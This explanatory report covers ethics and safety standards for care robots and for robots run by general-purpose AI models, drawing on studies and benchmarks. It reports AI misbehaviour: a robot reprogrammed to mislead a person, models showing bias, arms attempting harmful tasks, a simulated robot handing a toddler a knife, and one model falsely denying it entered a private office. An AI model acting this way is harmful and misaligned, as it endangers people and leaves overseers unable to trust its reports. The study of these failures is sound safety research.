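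Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes four types of ethical agent.

| Type | What defines it | Moor's example | A reminder robot of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | Robot jockeys that reduce the use of children in Qatar's camel races | Any reminder robot, however carelessly designed |
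| Implicit ethical agent | Designers have built ethical considerations, usually about safety, into its responses | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | One that stops after two reminders because its designer set that limit |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to different situations and works out what to do | The robots in Asimov's stories | One that weighs the danger of a missed dose against the user's right to refuse it |
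| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None exists |

Like a cash machine, a robot that follows a standard is an implicit ethical agent, meaning that it behaves well without representing any moral principle. In their editorial *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019) treat every autonomous system as an ethical impact agent until someone has assessed it. They say it becomes an implicit ethical agent through an ethical risk assessment, such as the one in BS 8611, and a redesign to reduce the risks found.

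The border between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes unclear. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan count a neural network trained on moral examples as potentially explicit if it can adapt to new situations, even though its designers may be unable to find a principle inside it. Moor thinks that full ethical agents are too ambitious a goal for researchers, at least for now, and that implicit ones are too modest a goal.

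Müller instead distinguishes two senses of machine ethics. The thin sense, which he equates with the ethics of design, covers any machine whose behaviour affects people, while the demanding sense concerns moral agents that can deserve praise or blame. On the classical view he describes, such agents must know about the world, control their actions, be able to act on reasons, and be capable of suffering or joy. Moor's explicit agent fits neither sense well, because it calculates with moral principles but cannot deserve blame for the result.

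Moor compares a robot that reasons about ethics to a chess program, which plays well without consciousness or free will. The comparison shows that a machine could select good actions without being a moral agent in the sense that requires those qualities. But people agree much less on whether a robot should report that someone refused a pill than on what counts as winning at chess.

### Why safety might not be enough

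In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made an influential case for machines that reason about ethics. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) quote the central passage in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Wallach and Allen argue that to trust machines that work away from their designers and respond flexibly to their surroundings, people need confidence that the machines will behave acceptably, and that this "goes beyond traditional product safety". To minimise harm, they argue, a machine must consider the harm its actions could cause and choose between them accordingly.

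The Andersons also start from the situations that designers cannot foresee, but they see other advantages. A machine can apply a principle consistently, whereas people get carried away by emotion. They also report Susan Anderson's view that an ethical machine should be able to justify its behaviour by stating the principle it used, which an implicit agent cannot do. In a later exchange, they add that acting well is more than avoiding harm. For example, a robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car.

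Formosa and Ryan list three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot may allow harm by doing nothing, for example when someone falls into a river. It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, or safety may conflict with another value, for example when a patient refuses medicine. They think a robot may need to make a moral judgement in these cases if handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

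These cases show that a robot can be safe and still behave badly, but they don't yet show that it has to reason about ethics. BS 8611 already covers harms other than injury, and a designer can build a robot to respect a refusal just as they can build in a speed limit. A rule telling the child-minding robot to block the way to the road wouldn't need a moral theory either. The case for explicit reasoning therefore rests on situations that nobody foresaw, or that vary too much for a list of rules.

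### Why critics prefer safe design

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that nobody has shown a need for machines that reason about ethics. They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but it only informs the human operator, who decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home likewise needs training and a good temperament, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

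Fabio Fossa replies to this in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight researchers each answer the critique. He points out that Corti is not autonomous. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole task also hands over the moral judgement. This seems right, and it applies to the reminder robot, which is alone with the woman when she refuses a pill. But the designer can still decide beforehand how the robot will respond. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor, thinks this is enough for the healthcare robots of the time. They need to establish the facts, such as whether the patient has asked for something, and then follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers use ethical principles to write those rules, so the robot doesn't need the principles themselves.

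Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that safe design already prevents the harms that ethical reasoning in robots is meant to prevent. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people do not use chainsaws in nurseries. If a machine is too complex to predict, its makers can restrict where it operates. Nobody could foresee the next move of the program AlphaGo, but this harmed no one because it could only play the board game Go. Robbins later developed the idea with the example of a dishwasher, which keeps the whole job inside a box and so avoids the accidents that a humanoid robot washing dishes might cause.

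Formosa and Ryan answer that confining some machines to a controlled environment would defeat their purpose. Restricting driverless cars to special zones would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and even inside a zone, one car could break down in front of another. A home is less predictable than the inside of a dishwasher but more predictable than a public road. The maker of the reminder robot can restrict its tasks to a timetable, a few phrases and a log, but cannot restrict what the woman says to it or who visits.

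The remaining objection concerns responsibility. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped develop the British principles, argues that people own robots and are responsible for them, so designers should keep robots as tools and avoid making them moral agents. Bryson also worries that people will blame a robot when they should blame its developer or owner, and Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people do treat robots as morally responsible. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

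Müller illustrates the mistake with a rule for a driverless car in AI4Europe's *Ethics for Machines?* (2021). In words, the rule is that the car must brake if a person is standing on the road, which sounds like an obligation. In symbols, the same rule switches on an output when one input is 1 and another is 0. A toaster follows a rule of the same form, yet it has no duty to avoid burning the bread. In his view, a good machine is one that serves human purposes well, as a good knife does, and its makers are responsible if the machine fails to contribute to the overall good.

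The argument shows that a robot has no obligations, but not that designers should never program one to calculate with moral principles. The Andersons themselves would blame the people who design and build a machine for its unethical behaviour, so in theory explicit reasoning need not shift responsibility away from them. In practice it could, because a company might tell an injured customer that the robot had made its own decision. That excuse would do little to protect the company under European product liability law if the robot was defective. The harder case is a robot that weighs everything as intended and still reaches a decision its user finds outrageous. She would then need to challenge the principle, which she can do only if the maker discloses it.

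Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replied in the joint response that commercial development had not even started. Regulators could address most of the worry about language with a narrower measure that stops companies from advertising a robot as "moral" or "caring", whatever software it contains.

### Unforeseen situations and the safe stop

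A robot that meets an unforeseen situation can stop and call a person. Fossa objects that a machine would not be autonomous, and would lose much of its appeal, if it froze whenever it faced a moral question. How serious this problem is depends on how often the robot has to stop. A reminder robot that asked for help once a month would still be useful, but one that asked ten times a day would be a burden.

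The answer also depends on whether harm would occur before a person could take over. A missed dose usually takes hours to do damage and a telephone call takes minutes, so the reminder robot rarely has to decide a new moral question alone. If the woman falls, the robot must act at once, but its designers can foresee a fall and program it to call for help. Stopping would fail in an emergency that nobody foresaw and that left no time to call anyone.

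Driverless cars come closest to needing their own ethical reasoning, since a car about to crash cannot consult anybody. But the law may settle the question in advance. In 2017 a German government commission ruled out choosing between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition, and prohibited offsetting one victim against another. A manufacturer can build such limits into a car, which would make the car an implicit agent. Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a machine that could reliably perceive and then choose between two unethical outcomes in real traffic was far beyond the state of the art. In an emergency, a car would also have little time to gather the facts that moral reasoning requires.

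A robot that reasons explicitly about ethics still depends on its designers' foresight, because it can weigh only the considerations it represents. If its designers included harm and consent but forgot privacy, it will ignore privacy in every new situation. The advantage of explicit reasoning is that designers may find it easier to list the considerations that matter than the situations in which they matter. Whether this is enough depends on how well robots can apply such a list, and in 2019 Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories.

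### A robot that simulates consequences

Winfield, Blum and Liu built one of these robots. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 cm square. The ethical robot, A, has to reach a goal beyond the hole. A second robot, H, stands in for a person. H cannot detect the hole and heads straight for it.

Robot A chooses its actions with what the researchers call a consequence engine. Every half second, it goes through the following steps:

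1. It receives the positions and directions of both robots from a tracking system.
2. It takes about 30 possible next moves and simulates what would happen to A and H over the next ten seconds after each one.
3. It gives each simulated outcome a danger score for A and another for H.
4. If H is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for H, even at some risk to itself.

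The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second is enough for 300 simulated seconds, or 30 moves of ten seconds each. The researchers explain the last step with a simplified case, in which 0 means safe and 10 means a probable fall into the hole:

| Robot A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
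| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the person at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

If A considered only its own safety, it would go left or stand still. Under the fourth step, A compares the scores for the person, finds that they differ, and selects the lowest, which is 4. It therefore drives into the person's path.

When only one robot, H, was at risk, A rescued it every time. A left its route and approached H, which turned away from the hole to avoid a collision, and A then continued to its goal. The researchers then added a second robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. According to a blog post by Winfield (2014), A rescued one robot in 16 of 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

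A had enough time to rescue one of the two robots. In the failed runs, it started towards one, noticed the other, changed course and reached neither in time. It succeeded in other runs because small accidental differences meant that it sometimes detected one danger first. The team had deliberately given A no rule for choosing between the two, partly because it thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule.

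Even without a subtle moral theory, A would probably have rescued at least one robot in most runs if it had picked one at random and stuck to its choice. But someone still has to decide whether a random choice is fair when both are in equal danger, and whether it would still be fair if one were a child. Engineers who leave such questions open are also making a decision, and in this case 14 of the 33 runs ended with two robots in the hole.

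The experiment shows that a simple robot can predict danger to others and act on the prediction in real time, but not that it could do so in a home. The researchers told A where the hole was, tracked the robots with external cameras, and ran the simulation on a laptop. And unlike H, a person might not turn away when a robot drives at her.

Critics call such machines "safety plus" because they only extend safe behaviour. Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply that someone who stops an inattentive child from walking into a hole both keeps her safe and acts ethically, because of the intention behind the act. They admit that robots have no intentions, but say that an ethical robot carries out its designers' good intentions. In saying so they concede most of Müller's position, because they locate the ethics in the design. They also quote a moral philosopher's more modest view that the robot can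 attend to one kind of moral consideration, namely consequences.

### One changed line

A robot that chooses actions by predicting their consequences can also choose harmful ones. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested this with two Naos, humanoid robots 60 cm tall. One stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other acted as an assistant and knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant predicted where the "person" was going and considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

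The assistant scored each action by how far from the wrong button everyone would end up. If d is that distance in metres, the score is:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Somebody who ends on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and somebody a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant calculated one score for the person and one for itself, and a single line of code determined which of them counted:

| What the assistant maximises | How it behaved |
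|---|---|
| The person's score | It pointed out the correct button when the person headed for the wrong one |
| Its own score | It walked to the correct button itself, whatever the person wanted, and sometimes blocked the way |
| The person's score with a minus sign | It pointed to the wrong button when the person headed for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who builds an ethical robot also makes an unethical one possible, because both need the same ability to predict what people want and do. They think the danger of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

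The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. Changing a sign in the code can also ruin an ordinary safety function, for example by making a robot speed up when it should brake. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit rules are a special weakness because an attacker can redirect the whole machine by changing a few of them. That is plausible, but they had full access to the code they changed and did not measure how hard an attack would be. Much of the danger also comes from the robot's model of its user, which a robot may have without any ethical rules. For example, a companion robot that predicts which farewell will keep a user talking can use that prediction against the user's interests.

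### How standards can govern a robot that reasons

People who want to check a robot's moral rules first have to agree on what the words in them mean. IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard, provides ontologies for this purpose, which are formal accounts of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. According to IEEE (2021), the standard contains definitions and axioms at different levels of abstraction, and developers can use it as a guideline or as a shared vocabulary between fields. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS Standard Receives IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award* lists its four domains: norms and ethical principles, data privacy and protection, transparency and accountability, and the management of ethical violations. *Standardizing an ontology for ethically aligned robotic and autonomous systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first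 industry standard to introduce such a structure for robot ethics.

A formal definition exposes disagreements about what a word means before anyone writes a rule that uses it. For example, a programmer may record a "refusal" whenever the woman doesn't take a pill within ten minutes, while a nurse would use the word only if the woman had said no. A rule about respecting refusals would then not work as the nurse expected. IEEE 7007 does not deal with particular applications, so the maker of a reminder robot would have to add its own definitions for pills and doses.

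Once the rules are precise, engineers can verify them formally, which means proving that the rules never lead to a forbidden action. Suppose the robot's decision depends on five facts: whether a dose is due, whether the woman has refused it, whether she has agreed to messages about this medicine, whether the danger of missing it is low, medium or high, and how many reminders the robot has given (zero, one or two). There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, and a program can check all of them to see whether the robot ever sends a message without her agreement.

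Suppose a programmer adds a rule that the robot must tell the daughter if her mother refuses a high-danger medicine after two reminders. This breaks the requirement in one of the 72 combinations. A tester who tried 20 combinations at random would miss it 72% of the time, but the program would find it and report the conflicting facts. Real verification tools do the same for much larger systems and for sequences of events.

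In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues showed how to formally verify that an agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong, so a robot that mishears a refusal can follow proven rules perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Verification is much harder for a neural network that learned its behaviour from examples, because there may be no explicit rules to check. Verification also cannot establish that a rule is right, since it could just as easily confirm that a robot follows a rule to report every refusal as a rule to report none.

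People therefore have to examine the rules themselves. Winfield, Michael and colleagues suggest that a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives do this, and that it also examine the training cases if a robot learns its principles. The robot should log every ethical decision, and the panel might review all of them during a probationary period. If 10,000 households each had two refused doses a month, the panel would have 20,000 decisions to review each month, so the probation would have to start with a few hundred homes.

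A standard must also limit who may change the robot's ethical rules once they are set. Vanderelst and Winfield would give neither users nor support engineers access to the robot's ethics settings, and would protect the rules with strong encryption. They suggest the robot could also check its rules against a secure server and switch off its explicit ethics if the check failed. They do not expect these measures to stop the most determined hackers, and admit that no technical step protects users against a dishonest manufacturer.

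Taken literally, a ban on user settings would go too far, because the woman must be able to decide who hears about her pills. A standard could distinguish her preferences, which she may change at any time, from the rule that nobody else may change them for her. The maker would still need a way to correct a bad rule. It could require two authorised people to approve each change, verify the new version, and record what changed and why. A robot that switches off its explicit ethics after a failed check also needs safe and respectful behaviour to fall back on, so the ordinary standards remain necessary.

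### The refused dose under both approaches

The designer of an implicit robot decides in advance what happens when the woman refuses a pill. The robot might remind her once more after half an hour, log the refusal and stop. If her doctor has marked the medicine as dangerous to miss, the robot also warns her of this once and offers to call the pharmacist. It messages her daughter only if the woman has turned that function on.

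The Andersons designed an explicit alternative, EthEl, which Formosa and Ryan use as an example of a machine that weighs possible harm against a patient's autonomy. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how quickly. EthEl then uses a principle derived from expert judgements to decide whether to remind the patient, accept a refusal or notify someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from missing a heart tablet rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 12 hours, and that the robot gives a weight of 1 to the wrong of reporting a refusal without permission. The robot reports the refusal once the harm passes 1, after six hours. It never reports a refused vitamin pill if the maximum harm from missing the pill is 0.

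The designer could work out these times beforehand and store them in a table, with six hours for the heart tablet and never for the vitamin. The robot would behave the same way, and a doctor could check the table quickly. The calculation becomes more useful when circumstances change, for example if she missed yesterday's tablet too. In either version, a person made the important moral decision by choosing the weight of 1. If her consent is supposed to be a firm condition, no amount of harm should outweigh it while she is competent to decide.

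Suppose the pharmacy has switched brands and she refuses because the pill is the wrong colour. Neither robot has any information about colour. The implicit one stops after the second reminder, while the explicit one keeps calculating the harm and eventually tells her daughter that she refused. Yet her refusal may be sensible, because the pharmacy could have made a mistake. A better robot would ask why she is refusing and offer to pass her answer to the pharmacist. A designer can build this in without knowing what the answer will be.

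The Andersons tested another of their systems by asking five ethicists whether they agreed with its decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the subject. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report that the most contested subject was whether a care worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change it. The Andersons themselves advise against autonomous machines where ethicists disagree, which is a reason not to let a robot decide whether to override a patient's refusal.

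Explicit reasoning could still have a smaller role. Adam Poulsen proposes that safe design should always take precedence and that a care robot may make ethical choices only within those limits. Poulsen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control before a collision. Similarly, the reminder robot could choose when and how to speak according to what its user values, as long as it never gives more than two reminders or sends a message without her consent.

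Susan Anderson also sees practical reasons to build programs that advise people before building machines that act alone. A doctor could use such a program to work out which missed doses justify a call, then discuss the answer with the woman and enter only the settings she accepts.

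## Do robots run by general-purpose AI models fit these standards?

Suppose the maker of the reminder robot gives it an arm and replaces its fixed timetable with a large general-purpose AI model. The woman still gets her reminders, but she can now ask the robot to find her glasses, bring her tea or fetch her pills. It has become a model-driven robot, one whose plans or movements come from the model rather than from programming for particular tasks. If it hands her the pills, it may also have become a medical device, although nobody at the company decided that it should handle medicine.

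### From a request to a movement

In one design, engineers give the robot a fixed list of skills, and a language model picks among them. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe a well-known version called SayCan. The language model estimates how likely each skill is to be a valid response to the request. A second estimate gives the probability that the robot can complete the skill in its present situation. The robot multiplies the two and carries out the skill with the highest product:

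score = p(skill fits the request) × p(robot completes the skill)

Suppose the woman tells the robot that she is cold. The model scores fetching a blanket at 0.6 and fetching a cup of hot tea at 0.3 (all numbers here are invented). The blanket is behind a closed door, so the robot has only a 0.2 chance of getting it, against 0.9 for the tea. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.12 for the blanket and 0.27 for the tea, so the robot brings the tea. Neither the score nor the chance of success measures danger, so the robot might still bring hot tea if she had a toddler on her lap.

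A newer design, the vision-language-action model, needs no list of skills. It is a neural network that takes in the camera image and the words of the request and outputs movements directly, usually as a short series of positions for the arm and hand. The robot makes these movements, takes a new image and repeats the cycle until the job is done. Some robots combine two models, one to plan the steps and one to produce the movements. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, add that general models such as Claude, which weren't built specifically for robots, have become surprisingly good at controlling them.

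### Where the list of intended uses runs out

A safety assessment under ISO 12100 begins with the machine's intended use. If a robot can perform 20 actions on 100 household objects in 10 places, its user can make 20,000 different requests. An assessor who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 3,300 hours, and would still have assessed them with the home in only one state. That matters because whether a request is dangerous often depends on the scene. "Put the cup on the table" is harmless until a small child sits down there. *GuardianBench* (2026), a test of such cases, notes that neither training a model on acceptable text nor limiting its low-level movements directly measures whether it recognises when a scene makes a request dangerous.

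The same request can also produce different actions. Many models choose their output partly at random, and even one that doesn't may act differently if the light changes or a cup has moved. An assessor who has seen the robot do a task properly once therefore knows little about whether it will do so again.

General-purpose AI models can also change faster than standards do. Parada (2026) announced version 2 of Google DeepMind's robot model on 30 July, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, and version 2.5 on 10 November, 103 days later, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Final approval alone has taken far longer than that for the second edition of ISO 13482. A maker can keep the old model on the robot until it has assessed the new one, but this also delays any improvement in safety.

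The method still works if the maker limits the uses it sells the robot for. Azeem and colleagues suggest that makers should validate robots for particular operating domains if nobody can show that a general model is safe for everything. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robot models, supports this with a test set based in scientific laboratories, where the safety performance of general models fell by an average of 32% in high-risk situations such as handling chemicals. An assessment made for a living room would therefore not apply to a laboratory.

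For the reminder robot, the maker might allow 30 named objects and exclude medicines and anything hot. The maker should enforce the list with ordinary software, because a model may not follow a list given only as an instruction. The robot would lose much of the versatility the maker wants to advertise, but the assessor would again have a list of uses.

### Who gets help, and what counts as harm

Azeem and colleagues tested how language models behave when their answers decide what a robot does. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small open model, sentences that a robot might complete to choose an action, and varied only the description of the person. In the role of a factory robot, GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to a "mute" person. Mistral chose disgust as the expression a robot should show on seeing a Jewish or Muslim person. When GPT-3.5 had to choose between a disabled and a non-disabled person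 to help cook dinner, it chose the non-disabled person in every pairing but one.

A robot that acted on these answers could pass every test of speed and force. An assessor using BS 8611 would find the problem only if they thought to vary the descriptions, and the exact word can matter. One model associated dirty rooms with "gypsy" people but not with "Romani" people, although the terms refer to the same group.

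Azeem and colleagues also asked four chatbots, in the versions available in December 2023, whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable for a robot. HuggingChat rated ten of them as acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted taking away somebody's mobility aid without permission. The researchers consider a system unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would a critical aircraft part in its first tests.

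That is a reasonable rule for a machine that could leave someone without a wheelchair. But the chatbots were filling in a table rather than controlling a robot, and the researchers ran each version of the prompt only once. They also counted it as a failure when a model rated a harmful task as feasible, even though a task can be both harmful and feasible. The acceptability ratings are better evidence, though all these models are now old.

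### Rules drawn from accidents and altered photographs

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark. One model took ordinary images of homes and offices and proposed dangerous additions, such as a small child next to the robot. A second model edited the images, and the first then wrote desirable and undesirable instructions for the new scenes. Other questions came from American hospital records of injuries. People labelled about 1,100 of the answers in the validation set, and a model's score is how often it agrees with them.

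The researchers also tested whether written rules help. They call a set of such rules a constitution and place it at the start of the model's instructions. They generated the rules in three stages:

1. For each imagined scene, a model writes rules that would prevent the bad outcome, for example never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
2. A merging program goes through thousands of rules and keeps a new one only if the constitution does not already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
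3. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process.

Asimov's First Law illustrates the third stage. Taken literally, it would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery involves cutting the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

The table gives some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column shows results after the researchers deliberately corrupted the model's judgements of good and bad but still told it to follow the constitution.

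| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when its judgement is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two general rules about being a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

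The best-known figure from the study, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the constitution in that row improved agreement by only about four percentage points, and two short rules did slightly better. Amending Asimov's laws made them worse. The long constitution helped most when the model's own judgement had failed, but the comparison overstates the benefit because the model without rules was given a vaguer question.

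Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because people can read and change them, and they want people to review each one before a robot uses it. The longest has about 50,000 words (at six characters a word), as many as a short novel. A committee could read it but would struggle to notice when two rules conflict. A shorter constitution of 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3%, which seems a better trade-off.

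Written rules can also have unintended effects. In a live demonstration, the system flagged cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items, and cutting an egg because they protected living things. The researchers regard whether to cut the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. They recommend no universal set of rules, since laws and customs differ.

The second version of the benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), is closer to what a robot has to do. It uses 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as the weight an arm can lift. In one scenario, taken from a hospital report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action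 would help.

On average, the three leading models named the right injury in 92.3% of written scenarios, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Accuracy fell further with video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When models had to point to objects that a robot could safely handle, between 38.6% and 75% of their answers broke the stated limit. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot, generally did worse.

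After further training that included 200 examples with worked reasoning, a Google robot model broke the limits less often than any of the major models. The same process produced both the training examples and the test, so the gain from training may be smaller in a real kitchen.

### What the newest tests found

Models have improved a great deal since then, but their judgement in physical situations remains unreliable. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test with 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the reference models, getting the complete decision right in 56.1% of the first group and 61.5% of the second.

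In December, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first through written questions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although, according to the researchers, it knew or suspected that it had.

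The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the three-in-ten rate of giving knives to toddlers should not be expected in ordinary use. The comparison is still the most useful recent result for writing standards, because it shows that a maker cannot determine how a robot will behave by questioning its model in text. The false denials are also a good reason to keep an ethical black box that records the robot's position independently of the model.

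Tests on real machines are rarer. In September the organisation Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled two-armed robots and received five clearly hazardous instructions. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time and almost nothing else. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) must use a slightly different count, since 22 refusals are 7% of 300 trials, not 3%.

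One of the tasks was to stab a baby doll, which hurts nobody, so a model that recognised the doll may have had no reason to refuse. That explanation does not apply to putting a screwdriver in a toaster, which can be dangerous.

Google's latest figures look much better. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts at misuse in a new open benchmark. However, Google tested its own model, and RoboHarm did not include it. Resisting a malicious user is also a different ability from noticing that a well-meaning user has asked for something dangerous, and the woman with the reminder robot needs the second ability far more often.

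*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) offers 13,200 clips for teaching that ability, covering both malicious instructions and harmless-looking actions that lead to fires, falls or electric shocks. Some teach the robot not to move at all. Staying still is right in the screwdriver case, but a robot that learns to do nothing whenever it is unsure may fail to bring a telephone to someone who has fallen.

### A safety controller that doesn't trust the model

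If the model's judgement is unreliable, engineers can put a simpler system between it and the motors. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach. In the top layer, the model reasons about the meaning of a situation, uses respectful language and considers safety before it acts. In the bottom layer, conventional systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance, and Google follows ISO standards for operating the robots safely.

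A conventional safety controller has its own sensors and checks each movement against fixed limits, whatever the movement is for. Suppose the model commands a 100 kg robot to move towards someone nearby at 0.9 metres per second, and the maker has set the limit at 0.33, the figure calculated earlier for contact with the chest. The controller slows the robot to 0.33 metres per second and stops it if the person comes too close.

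In the Google report, the model triggers the lower-level systems "when needed". Keeping them running all the time would be safer, because a controller that runs only when the model calls it will also fail when the model does not detect a person.

The controller cannot interpret the meaning of what the robot does. A robot can put down a hot cup slowly, gently and half a metre from a child without exceeding any limit, and the child can then reach for it and be scalded. The model has to prevent this. Sermanet and colleagues propose adding a separate "safety brain" that compares each instruction with a constitution before the robot carries it out. They did not build the complete system, but they tested a second model as a checker on seven driving situations. It caught every dangerous command with some constitutions, though seven situations is a very small sample.

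| Layer | What it does | What existing standards can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Limits speed, force and distance | Its reliability, under ISO 13849-1, and its limits, under the robot safety standards |
| Separate checker with written rules | Blocks an instruction such as handing a toddler a knife | That the maker documented and tested it, but not that its judgement is reliable enough |
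| General-purpose model | Interprets the request and decides where the cup goes | The same |

The bottom layer can be certified against standards because it consists of simple parts. Engineers know roughly how often a relay or a laser scanner fails, and can calculate how often two of them will fail together. Yang and colleagues list this kind of functional safety certification among the requirements that have no counterpart in rules for purely digital AI. A model that puts the cup in the wrong place has not broken down, so the failure rate of its parts can't be used to predict how often it will make that mistake.

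Testing alone could hardly fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets performance level d, a tester would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, equivalent to running 1,000 robots day and night for 125 days. At the 2026 release rate of Gemini Robotics models, the next model would come out before the test ended.

Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet these reliability standards. Until then, a maker who lists scalding as a hazard and relies on the model to prevent it is using a safeguard of unknown reliability. The maker may also be tempted to tell the authorities that the model has no safety function, because European law applies stricter rules to safety functions that learn. That claim would be hard to defend if only the model prevents the cup from scalding the child.

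The older order of measures, which puts design first, avoids the problem in many cases. The robot could carry hot drinks only in a cup with a locking lid, or the maker could put a thermometer in the gripper and program the controller not to pick up anything above 50 °C. Both measures replace a question of meaning with something a laboratory can test, but make the robot somewhat less useful. No similar measure exists for deciding whether a visitor is welcome or a remark is cruel.

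Even a perfect collision-avoidance controller would be a last resort. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that a robot relying on collision avoidance has already made a mistake. Cass wants companies to show that they learn from every failure. This is sensible advice, although iMerit would presumably benefit from supplying the data.

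### Is a constitution machine ethics after all?

Constitutions seem to revive the narrow project in machine ethics. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because they were written in English, which nobody could program into a robot. A model can now take rules in English, apply them to a scene its designers did not anticipate, and cite the rule that an action would break. Such a model is close to Moor's explicit ethical agent, and to the machines Susan Anderson wanted, which would justify their behaviour by stating a principle.

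Some companies go further and use such documents in training. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic intends its models to have, and Anthropic says the text directly shapes their behaviour. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects the models to draw on human concepts. Anthropic also warns that a model's behaviour may not match the document in every case, and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. A robot maker therefore cannot assume that a constitution written for a chatbot covers its robot.

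The opposing view is that a constitution is one more design measure, like a guard or a speed limit. People choose the rules, decide how to test them and are responsible for the result. The benchmark results support this view. In normal use, removing the written principles changed the score by only about four points, so most of the model's judgement came from its training. The rules mattered far more when that judgement was corrupted, much as a guard matters mainly when something goes wrong.

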